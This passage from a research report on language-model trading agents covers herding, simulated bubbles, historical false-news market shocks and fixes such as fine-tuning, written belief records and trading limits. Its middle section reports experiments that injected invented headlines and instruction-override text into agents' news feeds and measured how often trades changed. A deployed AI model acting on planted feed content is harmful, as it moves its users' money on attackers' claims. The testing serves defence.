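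The shared model is an obvious possible explanation for the similarity between portfolios, but the platform also regularly eliminated the weakest token. With fewer tokens to choose from, portfolios would become more alike even if every agent chose independently. Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. However, the fleet made about 100 transactions in an average ten-minute period, so ten sales could easily happen by chance.

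Different models can also change their holdings in the same direction at the same time. In *LiveTradeBench*, the average share of cash across all 21 models fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days during a rally in technology stocks. After the market fell sharply on October 10, most of the agents raised their cash holdings. They had received similar news and the same prices, so this doesn't show that they were copying one another.

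In Federal Reserve experiments described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is compatible with the rush into FEET, because thousands of agents can ignore the crowd and still make the same trade if they process the same information in the same way. The survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

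### Prices in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers can set what an asset is really worth. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had 20 agents, usually all running on the same model, trade a share for 20 rounds. The share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each round with equal chances, or 0.7 on average, while cash earned 5% interest. The share's value was therefore

0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14

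and it stayed at 14 throughout, because the experimenters bought back every share at a fixed price at the end. All the agents knew the odds of each dividend, so a high dividend told them nothing about later ones.

The agents put too much weight on recent returns when they forecast prices, and some markets developed bubbles. The bubbles were smaller when prompts suppressed particular biases and larger when prompts amplified them. Trading was heavier when the agents' forecasts differed more, so high trading volume could reflect disagreement rather than a shared overreaction.

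The agents' orders closely matched their stated forecasts, whereas models in some of the experiments described earlier acted against their own beliefs. The format may have encouraged this consistency, since each agent gave its reasoning, forecasts and orders in a single response.

In *Machine Spirits* (2026), some models drove prices up to 14.9 times the asset's fundamental value. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other agent produced a bubble in every run. But a price above fundamental value doesn't prove that each buyer misjudged the evidence. An agent that correctly expects others to pay 20 next round has a good reason to pay 16 now, even if it knows the share is worth 14. During Ouyang and Sui's bubbles, agents wrote that they were deliberately trying to profit from the rising price.

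*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) offers contrary evidence. In its simulated market, the asset's true value changed over time, and prices followed it more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. However, random traders are a weak baseline, and the average gap between price and value doesn't show whether prices overshot or lagged.

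Ouyang and Sui's market could provide a more direct test of overreaction to news. Halfway through, the experimenters could announce that the average dividend would rise to 0.8 and the final buyback price to 16. If the price jumped to 19 and then drifted back to 16, it would have overshot. Repeating the test with a mix of models in the market would show whether the overshoot was larger when all the agents shared one model.

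### Switching styles

Some theories of booms and crashes depend on investors changing how they trade, for example by switching from company accounts to price trends. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents change strategy for the reasons that behavioral finance predicts. For each of four models, 32 agents traded five stocks at actual 2024 prices, which their orders could not affect. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on company accounts and trading on price patterns.

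The prompts gave half of the agents each of four traits, in varying combinations. Agents with a trait were then compared with the rest:

| Trait in the prompt | Predicted behavior | Models that clearly showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the same style after losses | All four |
| Herding | Move to the more popular style | Qwen 2.5 |
| Sensitivity to relative profits | Move to the style that has earned more | GPT-4o mini |
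| Sensitivity to mispricing | Use company accounts when prices stray from value | None |

The results for herding and relative profits are weak because each was only just statistically significant, and one or two such results could easily arise by chance in 16 tests. The loss-aversion result is much stronger, but it shows that the agents could follow a described personality, not that they would behave this way unprompted. Loss-averse agents were also more likely to keep their style after a bad ten days, which is the opposite of churn.

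## False, old and repeated news

Anyone who can place an item in an agent's news feed has some influence over its trades, and a careless publisher can do as much harm as an attacker. The influence is greater if the agent overweights the latest item. In the takeover example, an agent that follows Bayes' rule raises its probability of a bid from 10% to 50% only if the report is nine times as likely when a bid is coming as when one isn't. The agent that gives its earlier beliefs half weight needs a report only three times as likely, so a much less convincing fake could make it buy.

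### Four ways a report can mislead

The possibility that a report is false limits how far even strong evidence should move a belief. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies will receive a takeover bid, and a signed statement from the buyer appears for 81 of those 100 and for 9 of the other 900. After reading one of these statements, an agent should be 90% confident that the company will receive a bid. If hoaxers then post equally convincing statements about 5% of the companies that have none, about 82 statements will concern companies that will receive a bid and 54 will concern companies that won't. The agent's confidence should then be 60%.

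An old report that looks new may be true, but the agent has already counted it. An agent whose estimate reached 25% after the takeover headline should keep it at 25% when the same story reappears with a later date. If the agent counts the story again, its estimate rises to 50%.

When many outlets repeat one report, an agent may count the copies as separate evidence. Three copies of the takeover headline would raise its estimate from 10% to 75%, though the correct estimate is 25%. Even an agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly makes this mistake if it doesn't know the copies share an origin.

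A source can also withdraw a report, sometimes one that was true at the time. For example, two companies may hold talks and then break them off. An agent that gives half weight to its earlier beliefs then returns only part of the way to what it believed before the report, as with the denial in the takeover example.

### An old bankruptcy and a hacked account

On September 7, 2008, a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company apparently turned up among the most viewed business stories on a Florida newspaper's website. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reports that a Google News program added the undated article to the search results, and that an employee of a financial information company found it the next morning while searching for recent bankruptcies.

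| Time | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee sends a summary to Bloomberg's service for traders | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg terminals | Rising |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

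The article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12, which was a clue that the article was old.

Investors could read the correction before trading resumed, but the shares still closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. They did not return to the level that Carvalho and colleagues predicted from the stock market, airline shares and oil until the seventh day. It looks as though investors' beliefs only partly recovered after the news was withdrawn. The researchers tested several other explanations and found support for none of them.

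In the second incident, at 1:08 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index lost 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes, according to the Press Herald. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the companies in the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The AP quickly announced that the report was false, and prices began to recover.

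### False reports since 2023

The fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023 had a much smaller effect. One Twitter account shared it at 10:06 a.m., and by 10:10 the US stock market had fallen 0.26%, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. The local fire department denied the explosion, and the market recovered. The Dumas Clarion reports that gold and US government bonds briefly rose, which suggests that some investors sought safety.

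Repetition can make one claim look like several, as happened with a false tariff headline on April 7, 2025. At about 8:30 a.m., a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, whether President Trump would consider pausing his new tariffs for 90 days, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces the false version, that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China, to an X account with about 1,100 followers, which posted it at around 10:11. An account with over 850,000 followers posted it about two minutes later. CNBC then put the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. An agent that counted outlets would have found several that agreed, even though none had confirmed the claim.

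In 2025, the total value of US shares moved by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 on a false report of a Trump tariff pause. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) puts the whole swing at 8% in about 30 minutes. The White House denied the report, and CNBC and Reuters withdrew it. But Trump did pause tariffs later that week, as the newsletter Signpost points out. An agent that bought on the false headline would seem to have read the evidence well if it were judged only by that outcome.

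Official sources also publish mistakes. On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account announced that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the price of US crude oil fell by as much as 19%. *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (Argus Media, 2026) reports that it was still 14% below the previous day's settlement at 1:40 p.m., though that figure includes any fall before the post. The post was deleted within minutes, and the White House confirmed there had been no escort. The Energy Department said its staff had captioned a video incorrectly. Oil recovered only some of its losses after the deletion, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

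An exaggerated report can take longer to correct than an invented one. In December 2026, AI companies found real weaknesses in some cryptographic standards, and executives and influencers speculated that much of modern encryption was at risk. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value within 24 hours. Some of the most alarming posts appeared on a Wednesday, and OpenAI and Anthropic explained that Saturday that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

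### The part automated traders played

The evidence doesn't show that a language-model agent was at fault in any of these incidents. The 2008 and 2013 incidents happened before such agents existed, and reporters covering the two 2026 incidents didn't blame one.

Older kinds of trading software may have contributed. By 2013, Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were selling their articles in a form that trading programs could read (Fortune, 2013). Programs could therefore react to news without a person, but this doesn't show that they reacted to the hacked account. One supplier of such feeds said it left Twitter out because it was too noisy, according to Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*.

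Some of the timing is also hard to explain if programs simply read a headline and traded on it. United's shares hit their low three minutes before the headline reached Bloomberg terminals. In 2025, the market began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the first known X post, and PolitiFact could not establish where the headline came from. Once prices move, a program can trade on the movement without reading any news.

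If a language-model agent caused a market swing, investigators might struggle to prove it. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found only one research system that logs the path from evidence to trade. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that no agent has traded on a false report.

### Invented headlines in experiments

Researchers can show that agents trade on false news by adding it to a feed. Wang and Saxena did this in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent made a single call to GPT-4o mini, which read prices, technical indicators and news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. They recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, added an invented item, and checked whether the action or order size changed. When they added nothing, the decision stayed the same in all 150 repeats.

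Invented news changed 62% of the decisions, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed only 14%. Two invented reports of about 30 words each changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. In a related test where each item was meant to push the decision in a particular direction, 87% of the changed decisions went that way.

The effect on profits was much less consistent. Wang and Saxena also ran the agent day by day through two months of past prices for six stocks, starting with $10,000 in cash and $10,000 of credit. One false item made hardly any difference to the final balance. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than in the run without false news, because prices were rising, and most of that gain came from one stock. The false good news also increased the agent's largest temporary loss by 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad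 news cost the agent $309 on average.

Losses were clearer in other experiments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes one in which researchers altered a single day's headlines, and annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at worst. In another experiment, 69% of the invented news items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

*TradeTrap* (2025) fed coordinated fake stories to two kinds of agent. The more flexible one overreacted to an invented crisis and an invented breakthrough, and its performance never fully caught up to the level it reached on clean news. The other followed a fixed procedure, and its returns stayed stable even though the fake stories influenced its decisions.

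Agents that trade on false news may simply believe a convincing lie rather than overreact. If an executive's arrest were real, selling the stock might be the right response, and the prompt didn't include how many of the headlines were fake. Two other results from Wang and Saxena point more directly to overreaction. In a small test on one stock, changing how a false report was presented, but not its claim, cut how often it fooled the agent from 100% to zero. This fits the human habit of responding to how striking evidence is instead of how reliable it is. Each false item of good news also led the agent to commit about $16,000, or 80% of its buying power, based on an unconfirmed report.

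### Larger models and teams of agents

Using a more capable model only partly reduced the effect. Wang and Saxena replayed five of their most effective items on five stocks. The items changed 65% of GPT-4o mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed unaffected when the prompt marked the added text as adversarial, but it changed 46% of its decisions when similar items appeared as ordinary headlines. Tests that label the fake items can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

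Adding as many as 240 other headlines to the feed didn't protect the agent. The agent mostly ignored news about the wrong company, which changed only 7% of its decisions. A cautious trading setting halved the effect on average but gave no protection on two of the five stocks tested.

Splitting the work among several agents helped in some arrangements:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false news |
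|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to a coordinator, who briefs the trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate, then the trader decides | 74% |

The coordinator combined the three analysts' views into a cautious summary, and the trader usually declined to act on it. The debate made the false report look like a consensus view.

All three analysts read the same feed, so this team couldn't distinguish a false report from a true one in the same words. The 9% is less reassuring than it looks, because the team would presumably ignore most true reports of that kind too. Wang and Saxena compared the teams' decisions on ordinary news but didn't test the teams on genuine breaking news.

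### What the checks cost when the news is true

Some defenses go beyond the article's text by verifying where a story came from or comparing it with other sources. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that does both.

**Dating a story by its first publication** would have exposed the United article as old, provided the agent's archive went back to 2002. Tetlock's method of comparing a story's wording with earlier stories could help with this, and it adds little delay when news is urgent. But it can also match a new event to an old story. If United had gone bankrupt a second time, the report would have looked much like the first. The agent should therefore check details such as the share price before it discards a matching story.

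**Merging copies of one story** is also quick, and it stops an agent from counting three copies as three pieces of evidence. But two similar articles may come from reporters with separate sources. Two independent takeover reports should raise an agent's belief in the takeover from 10% to 50%, but an agent that merges them stops at 25%. A correction also shares many words with the story it corrects, so careless merging could hide it. An agent can avoid both problems by grouping articles by origin and keeping corrections separate.

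A rule requiring a second independent source would have stopped an agent from buying on the tariff headline, but only if the agent had noticed that Reuters was citing CNBC. If the rule had exempted official accounts, the Hormuz post would have passed. A verified signature has the same weakness, since it confirms who published a claim but not whether the claim is true.

The drawback of this check is the delay. United's denial reached Bloomberg's readers 23 minutes after the first summary, and the hacked Associated Press account misled the market for only a few minutes. A half-hour wait would have outlasted both errors, but not the encryption scare, which lasted for days. Some true stories also have only one source for a long time.

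How much a wait costs depends on how far the price has already moved. Suppose a real bankruptcy would have made United's shares worthless. An agent that sold at $11.85, before the fall, would have saved nearly everything if the story was true and lost almost nothing if it was false, since it could have bought back at about $11.25. An agent that sold at $3 could save at most $3 a share, and would miss a rebound of $8.25 if the story was false. To justify selling, it needed to be this sure of the story:

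8.25 ÷ (8.25 + 3) = 73%

So waiting for confirmation costs the first seller the most. An agent that trades at the next morning's open is nearly always late, as Wang's replays showed for earnings news, so it gives up little by waiting and has the most to lose by selling in haste.

Delaying large actions limits the damage without requiring the agent to decide whether the story is true. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of a stock, and a report would push the price down 40% before anyone could confirm it. A limit lets the agent sell only a quarter of its position at once. If the report is true and the agent sells before the fall, it saves $1,000, instead of the $4,000 it would save by selling everything. If it sells at the bottom and the price recovers because the report was false, it loses $1,000 instead of $4,000. Wang and Saxena expect developers to adopt such limits first, because they need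 only small changes to existing systems. The Decoder reports that Robinhood notifies customers of every trade their agents make, but a notice sent after a trade doesn't delay it.

Limits matter more when many agents read the same feed. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each sold their whole position after one fake headline. They also sold after historical hoaxes, including the false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 such runs.

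An automatic freeze on orders and strict loss limits, both outside the model, prevented the simulated crashes. But every agent in these runs sold its whole position in a single order at almost the same time, which would make a crash more likely than in a market with more varied traders. A loss limit set to sell United automatically at $10 would have sold the shares on their way down to $3, just before the rebound. A freeze would have avoided that sale, but it would also have kept the agent from selling if the bankruptcy had been real.

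## Training and design that reduce overreaction and churn

Developers can change how an agent revises its beliefs or how it turns those beliefs into orders. Correcting the beliefs improves every decision based on them, but most of the evidence for doing so comes from number series and forecasting questions, not from agents trading on news. Limits on trading are simpler and work whatever the agent believes, though they can also make it miss a real change.

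### Asking for rationality

The easiest thing to try is adding a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told 12 models, released between 2022 and 2024, to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the standard theory of choice between risky options. The models then answered questions from classic psychology experiments. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second increase is only weakly statistically significant. Bini and colleagues call the improvement "economically modest".

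The small effect on beliefs is unsurprising because expected utility theory describes how to value outcomes once their probabilities are known. A model that follows it perfectly could still revise those probabilities badly.

Longer instructions did no better. On three questions about risky choices, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. A summary of common human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Another possibility is that describing a mistake in detail makes a model more likely to repeat it.

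Gao and colleagues' warning about extrapolation also described a mistake, yet it reduced the weight that Qwen3-32B put on the latest month's stock return. The model still favored recent winners, though, and the warning did not make its forecasts useful. Stocks with higher forecasts went on to earn slightly lower returns, just as they had without the warning.

### Training on correct forecasts

Gao and colleagues had more success when they changed the model itself. They generated 128 number series at each of six levels of persistence, which gave about 30,000 rounds of the forecasting game described earlier. For each round they calculated the correct forecast and trained Qwen3-32B to give it. If 60% of each value carries over to the next and the latest value is 10, the correct forecasts for the next two values are 6 and 3.6.

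These targets are averages over everything that could happen next, rather than the values that came up in the simulation, so each example is much more informative. The next value typically differs from the correct forecast by 20, and a model trained on simulated values would need many examples to average out that noise.

The researchers left the original weights alone and trained a small set of added ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. Each affected layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights *W*. The method adds a second path through two thin tables, *A* and *B*:

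output = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* is a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, it has 25 million weights. If *A* is 16 × 5,000 and *B* is 5,000 × 16, together they have only 160,000 weights, or 0.6% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Gao and colleagues stopped training when forecasts on a separate set of series no longer improved. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

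They then tested the model on new series. The table shows the error-on-revision coefficients and the standard deviation of the trained model's forecasts, beside the standard deviation that correct forecasts would have.

| Persistence | Coefficient | Spread, next value | Correct spread | Spread, value after next | Correct spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.073 | 4.0 | 0 | 12.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.059 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
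| 0.4 | −0.068 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 21.3 |
| 1 | −0.027 | 157 | Depends on the path | 157 | Depends on the path |

Before training, the coefficients ranged from −0.456 to −0.260. After training, none differs significantly from zero, although all six are still slightly negative and a small bias may remain. The model's forecasts of the next value are now close to correct at most levels of persistence. It still reacts strongly when persistence is high, so it has learned more than general caution.

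The trained model did worse when forecasting two steps ahead. In the series with no persistence, the correct forecast is always zero, but half of the model's two-step forecasts were above 10. The coefficient doesn't reflect this error because it is zero whenever the newer forecast is right, however wrong the older one was. An agent that traded on both forecasts would often buy because it expected a 10, then sell a round later because it expected a 0, even though it had received no useful news in between.

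### A cure or a reversal rule

Gao and colleagues also trained the model on real stock returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. They had no correct forecasts to train on, so they used the next month's actual return as the target. The weight on the latest month fell from 0.394 to −0.120.

The trained model now correctly predicts a reversal but overestimates its size. After a month in which one stock beat another by 10 percentage points, it forecasts that the first will return 1.2 points less than the second next month, more than twice the actual reversal of about 0.5 points. By that measure, the model still overreacts to last month's return, but now in the opposite direction.

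Two other results point to the same problem. When the trained model's forecast for a stock was one point higher, the stock's return was only 0.14 points higher on average, so the differences between its forecasts were about seven times too large. Its forecasts were also far too high overall, averaging 2.9% a month (about 41% a year compounded) while actual returns averaged 1.1%. The original model's forecasts were right on average. An agent that used the trained model to choose between stocks would do somewhat better than with the original model, but one that used it to choose between stocks and cash would probably hold too much stock.

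In the number series, the model therefore learned to judge how much of each value carries over and to react accordingly. In the stock data, it seems to have learned only that recent winners fall back a little, a rule that would fail in a market where winners keep winning. A researcher could test this by giving the stock-trained model artificial series with high persistence. If it forecasts reversals there too, it has learned the rule without learning to judge persistence.

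Neither experiment included headlines, so nobody knows whether training on numbers would make a model overreact less to news. Gao and colleagues think their method could apply wherever a developer can supply a correct forecast or a realized outcome. The biology tests described earlier are somewhat encouraging, because a Qwen model that Igoe and colleagues trained for the task made updates close to the right size from written results. But that model was trained and tested on the same kind of evidence, and going from number series to takeover rumors would be much harder.

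### Bayesian answers and real outcomes

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two training targets for models that receive evidence as text. In its flight recommendation task, a model has to work out hidden facts from a few observations. One model trained on the answers of an optimal Bayesian program, including the program's mistakes, and another trained on the true answers. The first came close to Bayesian behavior, but the second fell short.

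True outcomes are a worse training signal than a Bayesian teacher's answers because they are noisier. In the takeover example, 60 of the 240 companies with the headline receive a bid. A Bayesian teacher answers 25% for all 240. The true outcomes are 60 cases of yes and 180 of no, and a model has to infer the 25% from them. If it sees only a few such cases, it may learn their chance details instead.

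The middle layers of the Bayes-trained model held quantities from Bayes' rule, and transplanting its internal beliefs into the other model carried over part of its advantage. The Bayes-trained model had therefore learned something more useful than a list of good answers.

Real headlines rarely come with a known likelihood ratio, so a developer who wanted Bayesian training targets for news would have to use made-up news. An artificial feed about fictional companies could include rumors that precede a takeover bid 25% of the time and filings that precede one 90% of the time. No one has tested whether a model trained this way would interpret real news better.

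The alternative is to reward a model for forecasts of real events once the outcomes are known. Reinforcement learning can do this by giving a penalty equal to the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If an event's true chance is *q* and the model forecasts *p*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is smallest when the forecast equals the true chance. After the takeover headline, the average penalty is 0.19 for a forecast of 25% and 0.44 for a forecast of 75%. Over many events, this difference pushes the model away from overreaction. A single event may not, because a bid arrives a quarter of the time, and the forecast of 75% then gets the smaller penalty.

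The choice of training events also matters, because news archives contain more stories about mergers that people took seriously than about those nobody believed in. A model trained only on well-covered events would learn that coverage is usually informative, which is close to the mistake small models made in Lu and Zhang's test.

### A belief written down

An agent can also record its belief outside the model's weights. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that updates a short record at every step. The record holds a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. After each update, the agent searches the web, looks up a page or some data, or submits its forecast. It can take at most ten steps.

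Murphy tested this agent on 400 forecasting questions against an otherwise similar one that kept the full history of its searches but no running belief. He scored both on a scale from 0 to 100, on which always answering 50% earns 50. The running belief raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 0.4.

Most of the gain came on questions from prediction markets, where the prompt included the market's current price. Without the running belief, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4 on these questions, while repeating the price would have scored 81.5. The agents started with a good forecast, read search results and ended with a slightly worse one. Overreaction to the search results would produce this pattern, but Murphy did not test for it.

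The running belief also made the Gemini models more consistent. When Murphy ran the same market question several times, Pro's forecasts typically differed by 9.4 points without it and by 3.0 points with it. This could reduce churn directly, since an agent whose estimate varies by nine points between runs will keep crossing any threshold for buying or selling. Averaging several answers before each trade would also help. With five independent answers, a spread of 9.4 points would fall to about 4.2, but this would take five times as much computation.

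But a written belief does not prevent sudden jumps. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after it noted that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate then rose to 65% when the agent read that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had followed. Seven steps later, the agent had found almost nothing new, but it lowered its estimate to 28% because it finally considered that the site used static map images. The site did not show the name before the deadline.

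The jump from 5% to 65% implies that the evidence was about 35 times more likely if the site was going to change than if it was not. That ratio may be too high, or the 5% may have been too low for a question that existed only because of the order. The last drop is easier to judge because the agent had most of the relevant facts earlier and failed to use them. A trader following its estimate would have bought and then sold on old information.

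Murphy also tried an agent that applied Bayes' rule explicitly. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. Code then turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and updated the odds. This method scored 65.7 on 80 questions, worse than the 70.4 from letting the model write its own probability.

The code could raise every likelihood ratio to a power, which is the weight *b* in the two-weight formula. The best version used a power of 0.35, and several others did best at 0.05 or 0.2. At full strength, the model's ratings moved the forecasts much too far, partly because search results repeat one another, so an agent that multiplies their ratios counts the same fact several times. At a power of 0.35, a headline rated three times as likely to appear if a bid is coming than if one isn't would raise the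 takeover estimate from 10% to only 14%.

Older search results may do harm even when the agent has a good summary of them. In a smaller test, Murphy deleted everything except the current belief and the latest result. The score rose by 2.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 4.4, so the gain could be due to chance. The chemistry agents that Akke and colleagues studied also did better in some respects without their raw history.

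### When the gain is smaller than the cost

Correcting a belief often removes the reason to trade. Suppose an agent reads a headline and expects a stock to gain 50 basis points more than its other holdings over the next week. Buying and later selling costs 20 basis points, so on a $10,000 position the agent expects to make $50, pay $20 and keep $30.

Its record gives a different picture. Past forecasts of this kind led to only 30% of the gain the agent expected, so the corrected forecast is 15 basis points. The trade would bring in $15 on average and cost $20, for a loss of $5. (The stock forecasts of Gao and colleagues' trained model would need a larger correction. With their slope of 0.14, the 50 basis points would shrink to 7.)

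If the agent already owns the stock, the same corrected forecast is a reason to keep it. Selling now and buying back next week would also cost 20 basis points, so an agent that wants to own the stock in the long run should sell only if it expects a loss of more than 20. Costs alone therefore make it best to do nothing when the expected return is between −20 and +20 basis points, even if the agent forecasts perfectly.

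A developer might be tempted to skip the correction and raise the threshold. An agent that trades only when its uncorrected forecast is above 67 basis points makes exactly the same decisions as one that multiplies each forecast by 0.3 and compares it with 20. This works as long as the agent exaggerates everything equally. But suppose it exaggerates rumors fivefold and company announcements hardly at all:

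| News | Uncorrected forecast | Share that comes true | Corrected forecast | Worth trading at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor | 80 | 20% | 16 | No |
| Announcement | 40 | 90% | 36 | Yes |

The agent needs a separate correction for rumors and for announcements, because any single threshold that rejects the rumors also rejects the announcements.

### Bands, small steps and slower schedules

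The economist George Constantinides showed in 1986 that when trading costs are proportional to the amount traded, investors should let their holdings drift well away from the ideal mix before trading, and that they lose surprisingly little by doing so. This result supports giving an agent a no-trade band, a range around the ideal mix within which it leaves its holdings alone. When a position leaves the band, the agent trades only to the nearest edge, because trading closer to the ideal mix would cost more than it gains.

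Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Pedersen studied costs that rise faster than the size of the trade, as they do when large orders push the price. In their 2013 model, the best policy is to move part of the way toward a target in each period. This is partial adjustment:

new position = old position + *k* × (target − old position)

where *k* is between 0 and 1.

The two rules suit different problems. In the takeover example, a headline is followed by an equally strong denial. If an agent puts 1% of its portfolio in the stock for every ten percentage points of probability, its targets before the headline, after it and after the denial are 1%, 2.5% and 1% if it follows Bayes' rule, and 1%, 7.5% and 2.5% if it ignores earlier beliefs. The table shows how much each agent trades over the two days, as a share of its portfolio, with a band of one percentage point on either side of the target or with *k*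 at one quarter.

| Agent | Moves straight to target | With the band | In quarter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ignores earlier beliefs | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

The band eliminates most of the sensible agent's trading but only about a quarter of the overreacting agent's, because it filters out small changes and overreaction produces large ones. Quarter steps work much better for the overreacting agent, since the denial arrives before it has bought much. A band still works well against small random changes in an agent's estimate.

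Gârleanu and Pedersen's model also gives more weight to signals that last. Suppose a signal is worth 15 basis points on the first day. If 90% of its value carries over each day, the total is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 150 basis points, far more than the 20 that a round trip costs. If only 18% carries over, the total is about 18, and the trade loses money. The daily news tone that Wang measured was closer to the second case, since only 18% of the top-ranked stocks stayed in the top group from one day to the next.

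An agent can also decide less often. Wang's agents traded once a week, while the crypto agents that Barton and colleagues recorded took a turn about every five minutes. A weekly agent that receives the takeover headline and its denial in the same prompt has no chance to buy on one and sell on the other. It may also form better beliefs. In Agranov and Reshidi's experiments, people combined two signals much better when they saw them together than one after the other.

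Reading news in batches helps an agent that gives its earlier beliefs too little weight, because it discounts them once per batch instead of once per item. For example, five encouraging headlines should raise an agent's confidence to 96%. An agent that gives its earlier beliefs half weight at each update reaches only 89% if it reads the headlines one by one. If it reads all five at once, it reaches 99%, which is much closer but slightly too high because it still discounts the original base rate.

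### Costs in the reward

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning can make it pay for its trades during training:

reward = position × next return − cost rate × size of the trade

In the example above, buying on the headline and selling a week later would earn an average reward of −$5, so the agent should eventually learn not to do it. In a simulator with no trading costs, the same trade would earn +$15, and the agent would learn to make it.

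But the two parts of this reward are not equally easy to learn from. The cost is known exactly and appears on every trade. The gain is buried in noise, because a stock can easily move 300 basis points in a week for unrelated reasons. With that much noise, it takes about 1,600 independent trades to distinguish an average gain of 15 basis points from zero:

(2 × 300 ÷ 15)² = 1,600

An agent is therefore likely to learn that trading is expensive long before it learns which news is worth trading on. It could end up hardly trading while its beliefs remain as exaggerated as ever. If its owner later moved to a broker with lower fees, the churn might return. So it seems safer to train the model's forecasts separately and handle trading costs in ordinary code, which can be updated as soon as fees change.

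### Rules that change the size of the bet

Rules written into the prompt are popular because they need no training. Wang tested several on nine large stocks and index funds. In a pilot with three models, he added four risk rules: hold at most 25% of the portfolio in one stock, keep at least 30% in cash when the market is uncertain or falling, sell any stock that drops 8% below its purchase price, and prefer stocks trading above their 200-day average. Returns were 7.3 percentage points higher on average with the rules, which did better in eight of nine comparisons.

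The gain came mostly from how much stock the agents held and when they held it. Only about one point came from holding better stocks. Wang then tested each rule separately with GPT-5.6 Luna, using six pairs of runs per rule, and the higher returns disappeared:

| Rule | Share in stocks | Largest fall from a peak | Return | Part of the return due to stock choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rules | −28.1 | −8.0 | −7.5 | −3.4 |
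| 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 | −1.1 |
| Sell after an 8% loss | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 | −5.8 |
| Always 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 | −1.5 |
| Always 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Buy only if trend and news are both positive | −26.3 | −7.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |

All figures are changes in percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt. None of the changes in return is statistically distinguishable from zero.

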